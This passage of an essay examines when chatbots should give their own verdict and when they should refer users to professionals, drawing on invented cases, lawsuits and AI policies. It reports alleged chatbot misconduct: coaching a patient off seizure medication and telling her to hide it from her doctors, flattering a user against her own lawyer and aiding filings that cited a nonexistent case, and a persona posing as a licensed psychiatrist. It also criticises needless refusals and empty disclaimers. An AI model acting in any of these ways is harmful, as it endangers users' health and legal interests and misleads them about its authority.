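The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, opens with a good referral, though someone facing eviction might need it more than the company did. The first page warns the defendant to respond within thirty days or risk losing the case by default, and says to take the paper to a lawyer at once. It names an office that can help defendants without a lawyer find one, and adds that people who can't pay may be able to get help at a reduced fee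 or for free.

A good referral from a chatbot has four parts:

- **Which professional.** "A pharmacist" or "your deposit scheme" is more useful than "an expert", and often cheaper.
- **How soon.** The asker needs to know whether she has an hour, a week or a year, and what she loses if she waits.
- **What to bring.** This includes documents and dates, and the exact question to ask.
- **What the chatbot can say now.** Under the remainder test, this is everything that doesn't need a professional.

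"You may wish to seek professional advice" has none of them.

### A deposit and a deadline

Suppose Mira's flat is in England, and she now asks whether the landlord was right to keep £300 for the worktop. The worktop was ten years old, and £300 is the price of a new one. She and Tom moved out ten weeks ago.

The chatbot can already answer much of this. The tenants probably owe only for the life the old worktop had left, not for a new one. If worktops like this last fifteen years, this one had a third of its life left, so the landlord should keep £100 and return £200. If they last twenty, he should keep £150. He also doesn't need to know which tenant put the pan down if they rent the flat jointly.

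What remains is how to get the money back. A landlord in England must normally protect a deposit in an approved scheme. These schemes resolve disputes for free, on the basis of documents, if both sides agree to use the service. They usually stop accepting disputes three months after the tenancy ends, so Mira has about three weeks. A good reply might be:

"I'd apply to the deposit scheme this week, because you probably have only until the end of the month. On your figures, the landlord should return between £150 and £200. I'd include the tenancy agreement, the report from when you moved in, and anything that shows how old the worktop was. You don't need a solicitor for this."

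If the chatbot had just told her to consult a solicitor, she might have spent the three weeks waiting for an appointment. She could still have gone to court, but she would have had to pay a fee and might have waited months.

The referral would change if the landlord never protected the deposit. A court can then order him to pay a penalty of one to three times its value, which is £1,200 to £3,600 on a £1,200 deposit. Mira would have a claim worth taking to a lawyer, and the details of the tenancy would matter much more. The chatbot should ask whether she ever received the protection scheme's details and tell her how to check whether the deposit was protected.

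### A mother's tablets

Ruth and Paul disagree about their mother, who is 81. A doctor doubled the dose of her blood pressure tablets in March, and she has fallen twice since. Ruth thinks the tablets are making her dizzy and wants her to stop taking them. Paul thinks they should do what the doctor said. Last week Ruth took the tablets out of the pill box for three days and told nobody. They ask a chatbot who is right.

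A brother and sister disagree about whether a new dose of medication caused their mother's falls. To find out, someone has to measure her blood pressure when she is lying down and again when she stands up, and check what else she takes. The chatbot should decline to say what dose she needs, even if they agreed.

The AI can still settle much of the quarrel. Ruth is right that two falls soon after a higher dose are a reason to call the doctor now, because dizziness is a common side effect of such tablets. Paul is right that they shouldn't change the dose themselves, since stopping some of these drugs suddenly can be dangerous. Even if the tablets were harming her mother, Ruth was wrong to remove them secretly, because the doctor needs to know which ones her mother took. If their mother can understand the choice, she should make it, because the tablets are hers.

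The AI should then tell them to call the doctor's surgery or a pharmacist today. They should have ready a list of everything she takes, including anything bought without a prescription, and the dates of the falls, the change of dose and the three missed days. They can ask, "Could the higher dose be causing the falls, and what should she take until you've seen her?" If she has fainted, hit her head or become confused, they should get emergency help first.

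A chatbot should keep to a referral like this when the user argues, because giving way would show that it never considered an examination necessary. Suppose Ruth replies that the surgery never answers the phone and asks how to reduce the dose gradually. The chatbot can help her find another pharmacist, but it still hasn't examined her mother, so it can't supply a schedule.

Bowen Wan's parents allege something much like this. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle with epilepsy, died in February 2026. In a lawsuit filed on October 27, her parents claim that ChatGPT drew up a plan, without a doctor's approval, to take her off her seizure medicine in about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Helped Woman Quit Seizure Medication in 25 Days*, which draws on a New York Times report, says that the chatbot first suggested consulting a physician but later supported her in making changes on her own. Her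 parents also allege that it encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has called the death heartbreaking and pointed out that she used an older model, GPT-4o, which it has since withdrawn from its consumer app.

The examination plainly mattered most in Wan's case. According to NDTV's *Woman Dies After Allegedly Reducing Epilepsy Medication On ChatGPT's Advice*, the risk of reducing such a drug depends on the type of epilepsy and the patient's history of seizures, so a neurologist has to assess each patient individually.

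The parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI should have banned all prescription guidance. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they note that the company's published rules for its models firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance on regulated medical advice. The comparison is embarrassing for OpenAI, but a ban on all prescription guidance would go too far if it also stopped a chatbot from saying "don't stop taking this, and call your neurologist today". A firm rule against helping users plan unsupervised medication changes would have covered what the parents describe.

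### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The best-known American lawsuit over a chatbot's legal advice grew out of a client's disagreement with her lawyer. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability benefits claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and signed a release giving up future claims. A year later, she suspected the settlement had been a mistake, but her lawyer wrote that there had been no errors and that the release prevented her from reopening the case. According to National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded this correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT answered that he was.

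She dismissed her lawyers and asked the court to reopen the case. The court refused in February 2025. Nippon Life says ChatGPT helped with at least 44 filings, one of which cited a case that doesn't exist. In March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* puts the claim at $10.3 million.

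If the allegations are true, ChatGPT sided with the asker against her absent lawyer on a point where he was right. "See a lawyer" would also have been a poor reply, since she was quarrelling with the one she had. A better reply would have separated her two questions. ChatGPT could have judged from the letters whether her lawyer had been curt with her. On the law, it could have told her that he was probably right if the release covered all her claims. It could then have suggested that she pay a different lawyer for an hour, bring the release and the settlement, and ask whether either contained an exception.

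In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026). Nippon Life answers that a company is responsible for its tools. Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent, because it also praises ChatGPT for helping people without lawyers. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since a book of legal forms also helps people without lawyers but doesn't practise law. Unlike ChatGPT, though, a book can't read the letters someone has received and side with her against the sender.

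The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. Nippon Life relies on the older Illinois statute, which legislators wrote for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 ban on corporations, which Kalish considers the more obvious fit. *Designed to Cross* argues that developers should build the line between legal information and legal practice into their systems instead of relying on disclaimers. This would prevent some harm, but Dela Torre's first question would be hard to catch because it seemed to be about how a man had treated her.

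### Policies and laws in 2026

In October 2025, a change in OpenAI's rules led many people to conclude that ChatGPT would stop discussing law and medicine. The company's *Usage policies* forbid using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied publicly that the clause was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed. An earlier version had similarly restricted developers who built products with OpenAI's models.

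The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, also concluded that users could still ask for such advice and that the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability. If ChatGPT told Mira that this policy prevented it from saying whether her landlord had overcharged her, she would have good reason to doubt that claim.

Legislators have tried to draw the line. The law firm Dechert reports that the original version of a New York bill, S7263, would have barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed person may give. It would also have let users sue. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), the bill's sponsor was concerned about chatbots that falsely claim to be licensed, but the wording covered much more. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice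 Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where information ended and professional practice began. A cautious company would probably have avoided the whole subject.

The Senate amended the bill on May 26, 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would forbid a company from knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, even if the company notifies users that they are talking to a machine. Users could no longer sue under the bill, but the attorney general could seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows no vote by the full Senate after that. The amended bill would give a chatbot no reason to decline Mira's question, provided the chatbot didn't pose as her lawyer.

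Impersonating a doctor or lawyer deserves a ban because users who believe the chatbot have no reason to follow a referral to a real one. In its lawsuit against Character.AI, Pennsylvania alleges that a character called "Emilie" told a state investigator she was a licensed psychiatrist and gave him a false licence number. In WUWM's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), Character.AI told NPR that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that every chat carries a disclaimer.

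Other laws restrict what a chatbot may do even when it discloses that it is a chatbot. By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 bars many chatbots from expressing what they present as their own opinions to a minor, even if the minor asks, and from encouraging a minor to avoid licensed professionals (Legal 500, *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors*, 2026).

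Suppose a sixteen-year-old in Buffalo asks whether her father was wrong to read her diary. A chatbot covered by the law would have a legitimate reason to withhold its opinion. But the openness test still applies, so it should tell her it can't give one and suggest an adult she could ask. It could probably also explain how people usually think about privacy between parents and teenagers.

### How well chatbots refer

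Much of the evidence on referrals comes from medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for a good reply to each one, and a language model checks replies against them. One group tests emergency referral, where a model loses points for missing an emergency and can also lose them for sending someone to hospital needlessly. Another tests context-seeking, or asking for important missing details.

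OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% overall, against 32% for GPT-4o. Models were generally better at referring emergencies than at seeking context. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 46% on a subset of especially hard conversations, where o3 had scored 32%. OpenAI made the test and sells the models, though the criteria came from 262 doctors who took no part in the grading. Newer models probably score higher.

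*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health product, launched that January. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied the details to get 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the clinicians thought necessary. When a borderline case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the product tended to give less urgent advice. So if Paul tells the chatbot during a quarrel that Ruth always exaggerates, it could tell them to wait longer before calling a doctor.

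These were written cases, and real patients may do worse because they don't know what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to read a medical scenario, then say what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenario, the language models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, and chose the right level of care no more often than people without them. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the poor results were partly due to people leaving out details that the models needed. A chatbot could avoid some of this problem by asking Ruth and Paul when the falls happened.

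Standard warnings have almost disappeared from AI answers to medical questions. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models and in fewer than 1% from 2025 models. The drop is less alarming than it sounds, because "I am not a doctor" doesn't tell anyone which doctor to see or how soon. It would be a real loss if specific referrals had disappeared too, but the study counted disclaimers, not referrals.

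### People who can't reach a professional

All of this assumes the asker can get to a professional, and many people can't. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds US legal aid, reported in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. The organisations it funds had to turn away about half of the requests they received. Most of these people will get no answer if an AI only tells them to see a lawyer. In a dispute over a deposit, that response also leaves the money with the landlord, as any refusal to rule would.

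People seem to be using chatbots to fill the gap. TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* cites a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF in which about a third of adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court papers filed by people without lawyers.

But bad advice can be worse than none. Wan's parents say it caused their daughter's death. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Errors can also hurt people who never used the chatbot. Nippon Life had to answer dozens of filings in a dispute it had already settled.

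These lawsuits prove that errors can be terrible, but they are a skewed sample and can't show how common errors are. Nobody sues because a chatbot correctly told her she had three weeks to claim her deposit, and someone who got no answer and gave up rarely sues either.

Chow's threshold for ruling, 1 − *D*/*W*, takes account of both the cost of errors and the cost of declining. Suppose a wrong answer about a deposit costs Mira 10 units. If a free adviser can see her tomorrow, declining costs only 1, and the chatbot should be 90% sure before it rules. If she can't reach anyone before the deadline, declining might cost 6, and 40% would be enough. (With two possible verdicts, the likelier one always has at least a 50% chance, so the chatbot should always give its best guess and say how unsure it is.)

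A wrong answer about the tablets might do 1,000 units of harm. Even if declining does 60 because the nearest doctor is hours away, the chatbot would need to be 94% sure of a dose before prescribing it, and it can't be that sure without an examination. Lack of access is therefore a strong reason to say more about a deposit but only weakly supports prescribing.

It is also a reason to make better referrals. Ruth may not get through to the surgery, but a pharmacist might talk to her today without an appointment. A tenant in the United States who can't afford a lawyer may be able to get help from a legal aid office, a law school clinic or a court self-help centre. The chatbot should ask what she can afford and how far she can travel, then check that the place it suggests is open and takes cases like hers. If it can't find one, it should say so and help her prepare to handle the dispute herself.

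## Questions with no right answer and choices that belong to the asker

Priya has a job offer in Leeds. Her partner Jonas wants to stay in Bristol, because his father is ill and lives ten minutes away. They have compared salaries, rents and train times, and they agree on all the figures. They ask a chatbot whether they should move.

The chatbot has the facts and has heard both sides, and no solicitor or doctor could settle the question for Priya and Jonas. It could still decline to rule because no standard makes either choice the right one. It could also decline because the choice belongs to them, even if it thinks one option is better.

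### The *Nuclear Weapons* opinion

Gellius swore *non liquet* about a case with poor evidence. International lawyers also use the phrase in a stricter sense, for a court's finding that the law itself gives no answer. The usual example is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The United Nations General Assembly had asked for an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Court may decline such requests, but the judges voted thirteen to one to answer.

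The judges answered most of the question. They found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule bans them completely. They also agreed that any use must comply with the United Nations Charter and the law of armed conflict.

The judges then had to say whether any use of nuclear weapons could comply. They split seven to seven, and the President cast the deciding vote. The Court held that using these weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

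The seven judges who voted against this conclusion did so for very different reasons. Koroma (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, thought that using the weapons would be unlawful in every case, even to save a state. Judge Rosalyn Higgins thought the weapons were not unlawful in themselves, and she objected that the Court had failed to give an answer. In her dissent, published by the International Court of Justice (1996), she wrote that the Court "effectively pronounces a non liquet on the key issue". She found this inconsistent, because the Court had just rejected arguments that the question was too vague to answer or would require the judges to make law. In her view, it is the job of judges to apply general rules to difficult situations.

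Judge Vereshchetin defended the result. He argued that even if a court must always settle a dispute between two states, here the Assembly had only asked what the law was, and a court that finds a gap in the law should report it. His argument also applies to a chatbot, because its verdicts are advisory too.

But the Court didn't make clear whether the law had a gap, so the Assembly couldn't tell whether it needed a new treaty or better evidence. The Court blamed both the state of the law and "the elements of fact at its disposal". If the law had no answer, more facts wouldn't have helped. The law might have had an answer, though, if the judges merely didn't know whether a state could use a small nuclear weapon without killing civilians.

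### Manageable standards

American courts sometimes decline a case because they have no suitable standard for deciding it. This is part of the political question doctrine, which leaves some issues to Congress, the president or the voters. The main test comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, although many people had since moved to the cities, so a vote in a rural county could count for several times as much as one in Memphis. Charles Baker, who lived in the Memphis area, sued. Justice William Brennan wrote that a political question has at least one of six features:

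- The Constitution assigns the issue to another branch of government.
- Courts lack "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for resolving it.
- A court would first have to make a policy choice that isn't for judges to make.
- A ruling would show a lack of respect for another branch.
- There is an unusual need to stick to a political decision that someone has already made.
- Different branches might embarrass the country by giving different answers.

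Most of these concern who should decide, or what would happen if a court did. The second comes closest to meaning that the question has no answer. Brennan found none of the six in Baker's case, and the Court ruled six to two that federal judges could hear it. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that judges would have to choose between competing theories of political representation. Two years later the Court chose one, requiring districts with roughly equal populations. Judges have applied that standard without much trouble since, though Frankfurter could fairly reply that the Court had still made a choice rather than found an answer.

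In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal judges can't decide when a party has gone too far in drawing districts to favour itself. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the results could seem unjust, but he saw no manageable way to judge how much was too much. Justice Elena Kagan answered that judges didn't need an exact limit to recognise an extreme case. An expert had generated 3,000 maps of North Carolina from the state's own non-partisan criteria, and every one would have given the Democrats at least one more seat than the real map did.

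Kagan's point carries over to private quarrels. A chatbot may have no standard for saying how much a parent's illness should count against a career, but it can still say that Priya would be wrong to accept the job and sign a lease without telling Jonas. It also needs less from a standard than a court does, because it doesn't have to rule consistently on thousands of strangers and can give Priya and Jonas reasons that fit their own lives and let them object. Most family quarrels can't be settled by a formula, but that is rarely a good reason for a chatbot to decline to judge.

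### No answer, unknown answers and disagreement

A chatbot that declines to say whether Priya and Jonas should move might make any of the claims in this table. The claims sound alike, but each would leave the couple with something different to do.

| Claim | When it is true | What the couple could do |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | One choice may be better, but the chatbot can't tell which. | Find out more, for example by spending a week in Leeds. |
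| "People disagree." | Sensible people give different answers. | Look at their reasons, since some may be mistaken. |
| "There is no right answer." | Neither choice would be better even if they knew everything. | Stop looking for the better choice and agree on a fair way to choose. |

Disagreement is the weakest of these reasons for declining, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer, such as whether a husband may read his wife's messages.

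OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about the document that describes how its models should behave, says that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". This could mean that no answer is correct, or that one is correct and some people reject it. Either reading supports the essay's explanation of why a company should publish its rules, but the second would be much too weak a reason for an AI to decline to rule on a dispute.

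The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related point in his essay "Objectivity and Truth" (1996). Someone who has weighed both sides and can't decide may say he is uncertain. If he says there is no right answer, he is making a further claim, and he needs an argument for it as much as someone who picks a side does. So "there is no right answer" is a stronger claim for a chatbot to make to Priya than "I'm not sure", even though it sounds more modest.

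### Dworkin, Raz and Chang

Dworkin believed that hard legal cases nearly always have right answers, even when good lawyers disagree about them. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a grandson poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the will. New York's law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin concluded that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that a judge should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. A developed legal system has so many statutes, decisions and principles that an exact tie between two answers should be very rare.

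If the same is true of the move, one choice is probably better, and the chatbot should look for it and give its best guess. Priya and Jonas's years of promises and arrangements can favour one answer much as precedents do. But the comparison is limited, because Dworkin's judge has to decide which side already has a right to win, and perhaps neither Priya nor Jonas has a right to the other's agreement.

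Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options, such as a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. The same could be true of the move. Suppose Priya and Jonas can't rank Leeds and Bristol, and then the employer adds £500 a year to the Leeds offer. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made Leeds the better choice. But the couple are as torn as before, which suggests that the options weren't equal.

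This argument has a gap, because ignorance would have the same effect. Suppose one city is better for them, but as far as they know the difference could be worth anything from £20,000 a year in favour of Bristol to £20,000 in favour of Leeds, with every value equally likely. The extra £500 raises the chance that Leeds is better from 50% to just over 51%, so they would still feel torn even though there was a right answer. A chatbot therefore can't infer from their indecision that no right answer exists.

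If Raz is right about the move, either choice is reasonable, and the couple may do what they want. Neither is making a mistake by wanting a different city from the other. That is useful to hear during a quarrel, but it doesn't settle what they should do when their wishes conflict. The chatbot could suggest taking turns, or trying Leeds for a year while Jonas spends every other weekend with his father.

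The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that neither option need be better and that they need not be equal, but she thinks they can still be compared. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she calls such options "on a par". Her argument can start from a terrible job in Leeds, clearly worse for the couple than staying in Bristol, which is then improved a little at a time until it becomes Priya's actual offer. Chang thinks that no single small improvement could turn comparable options into incomparable ones, so the actual offer must be comparable with Bristol too. Critics reply that the same reasoning would prove that taking away grains of sand never turns a heap into something else.

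On Chang's view, the couple can still learn something by comparing the options. Although £500 makes no difference, £30,000 might, and so might a sister who could move in with Jonas's father. The chatbot can help them work out how large a change would make one option better. Chang also thinks that when options are on a par, people can create a reason to choose one by committing themselves to it. If Priya makes caring for Jonas's father part of her own life, that can make Bristol right for her. A chatbot can point this out but can't make the commitment for her.

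A chatbot can reply without settling this debate. All three philosophers would want it to compare the options first and say so if one is clearly better. If the comparison is close, the honest reply is usually something like "I can't find a reason that decides this, and there may not be one." The couple could stop looking too early if the chatbot wrongly told them that no right answer exists, and Jonas could lose the argument for no good reason if it wrongly told them that one does.

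### "Should I break up with my boyfriend?"

A chatbot might decline to say which option it thinks is better because the decision belongs to someone else. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) applies this idea to a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer", the company wrote, but should help her think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons.

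A few months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. A model like that might tell anyone who sounded fed up to leave, so the caution was understandable.

OpenAI then put a similar example into the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of October 27, 2025 added a section on supporting users' ties to the wider world. In that version, a user who isn't sure she still likes her boyfriend asks whether to end the relationship (OpenAI, 2025). In the approved reply, the assistant tells her that only she can decide what is right for her, then asks when things began to change. In the forbidden reply, it says yes and claims that merely asking the question shows the relationship is over.

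This pair of replies doesn't show whether a good answer would be allowed, because the forbidden reply both gives an answer and reasons badly from a single sentence. It's unclear, for example, whether ChatGPT could ask about the relationship for ten minutes and then say, "From what you've told me, I'd lean towards ending it, mainly because you've dreaded seeing him since the spring."

The section also has the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. Users can override the default of taking no stance on moral questions such as euthanasia, which has a lower level. Read literally, these rules let a user get ChatGPT to take a side on euthanasia by asking, but not on whether she should leave her boyfriend. OpenAI says that rules nobody can override are mostly for catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and the like, and a view on a break-up is an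 odd addition to that list. Most of the section, however, is meant to stop chatbots from cutting lonely people off from their friends. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that OpenAI has also added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests. A firm rule makes sense for that danger, and the break-up example may have the same authority only because it is in the same section.

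OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. Its summary of the August 2026 revision lists no change to advice about break-ups. Another revision that autumn added guidance on human agency and adjusted some default behaviour, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, so the example may have changed.

### The argument from autonomy

OpenAI doesn't spell out its reasoning in full. The Spec says that a model should support users in acting autonomously and should not make decisions for them, which suggests an argument like this:

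1. Whether to stay with her boyfriend is the asker's own choice.
2. The choice is fully hers only if she weighs the reasons herself.
3. A verdict from the chatbot would probably replace her own weighing.
4. The chatbot can help her weigh the reasons without giving a verdict.
5. So it should help her in that way and withhold the verdict.

The first premise is true. She needs nobody's permission to leave, and her boyfriend has no right to make her stay. She may be asking whether she is allowed to leave someone who has done nothing wrong. If so, the chatbot can tell her that she is, and doing so supports her autonomy.

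The second premise is plausible if "herself" doesn't mean "alone". People talk to friends before they end a relationship, and the decision is still theirs. Raz's account of authority helps to explain why. An authority's order is meant to replace the reasons a person would otherwise act on, whereas advice is one more thing for her to consider. A soldier ordered to leave a village isn't supposed to reconsider whether to go, but a woman whose friend says "I'd leave him" can ask why, and can discount the advice if she decides the friend has never liked him.

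The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is about how people react. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give it some support, since one conversation with a flattering chatbot changed how willing people were to repair a real relationship. But those chatbots took the user's side, so the results don't show that people stop thinking when a chatbot gives an honest opinion with its reasons and the best case against it. The premise is more likely to be true of someone who is desperate, or who already asks the chatbot what to do about everything. With someone like that, the chatbot could reasonably hold back its opinion for a while and first ask what they think.

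Questions and lists can steer her as much as a verdict can, and less openly, but the fourth premise assumes they are neutral. A chatbot that asks five questions about what annoys her and one about what she would miss is pushing her toward an answer, and she can't argue with a view it never stated. If the chatbot already has an opinion, telling her may leave her freer than hiding it behind questions.

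Another problem with the argument is that she chose to ask for a second opinion, and a chatbot that refuses one for the sake of her autonomy overrules that choice. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an explicitly tentative proposal from a research organisation, describes an AI as an adviser and "not a decision-maker". But it adds that "if they're asking for a recommendation and you have enough context, give it".

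In one of Forethought's examples, an executive has to divide computing power among four teams and asks an AI how to handle the meeting. In the model reply, the AI first questions whether he should make such an important decision in a meeting where teams lobby him. When he says he has no time for anything else, it recommends a larger share for one team and admits that its view of what is good for society influenced the advice. He can still ignore that advice. A chatbot could treat the question about the boyfriend the same way, first asking whether she has to decide tonight and whether she has options besides staying and leaving.

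One argument for OpenAI's policy survives these objections. A chatbot that is slightly too quick to say "leave him" could affect far more relationships than a friend with the same bias. This is a good reason to test chatbots for the bias and to have them say "I'd lean towards" instead of "you should". It isn't a reason for silence, because silence on the same scale would keep many people in their current relationships.

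### What the chatbot can still rule on

Suppose the user adds that her boyfriend took £900 from her account without asking. "Only you can decide what's right for you" would now be a shameful reply, because it treats the theft as a matter of taste. He was wrong to take the money and owes it back, and she would be justified in leaving him over it. Whether to leave is still her choice, but she can make it after hearing those verdicts. The Spec seems to require them, since OpenAI tells its models to answer plainly, without "false neutrality", when a question has no moral ambiguity.

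If a user's partner has hit her, the chatbot should say that this was wrong and that she has every reason to leave. It should be more careful about telling her to leave tonight, because violence can get worse when a victim tries to go. A domestic violence service can help her plan a safe way out. The chatbot should tell her that it is holding back for her safety, instead of talking about her autonomy.

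An AI can decline to rule because a choice belongs to the asker only if she still has that choice to make. This reason applies to "Should I leave him?" but not to "Was I wrong to read his messages?", which is about something she has already done. Replying that only she can decide would evade the second question. The reason also doesn't apply when the choice belongs partly to someone else. If Jonas alone asked whether he and Priya should stay in Bristol, the chatbot couldn't tell him that it was up to him, because the choice is also Priya's.

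A decision that belongs to the askers can contain a smaller question with a definite answer. Suppose Priya left a job she liked when she and Jonas moved to Bristol for his career, and he promised that her career would come first next time. Jonas admits he made the promise but says nobody can hold him to it now. The chatbot can rule that the promise still binds him.

Raz thought that a promise adds weight to one side and also excludes some of the reasons a person could otherwise have acted on. Jonas can't justify staying in Bristol by saying that he likes his friends there and would find moving a nuisance, since the promise was meant to exclude reasons like these. His father's illness is different if neither Jonas nor Priya foresaw it when he made the promise. It may excuse him from moving this year, but he would still owe Priya something.

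The chatbot could leave the decision about Leeds to them, but first tell them, "Jonas, you did promise this, and not wanting to move isn't enough to get out of it. Your father's illness might be. If you both decide to stay for him, you still owe Priya something, such as a date to revisit this or help finding a similar job near Bristol."
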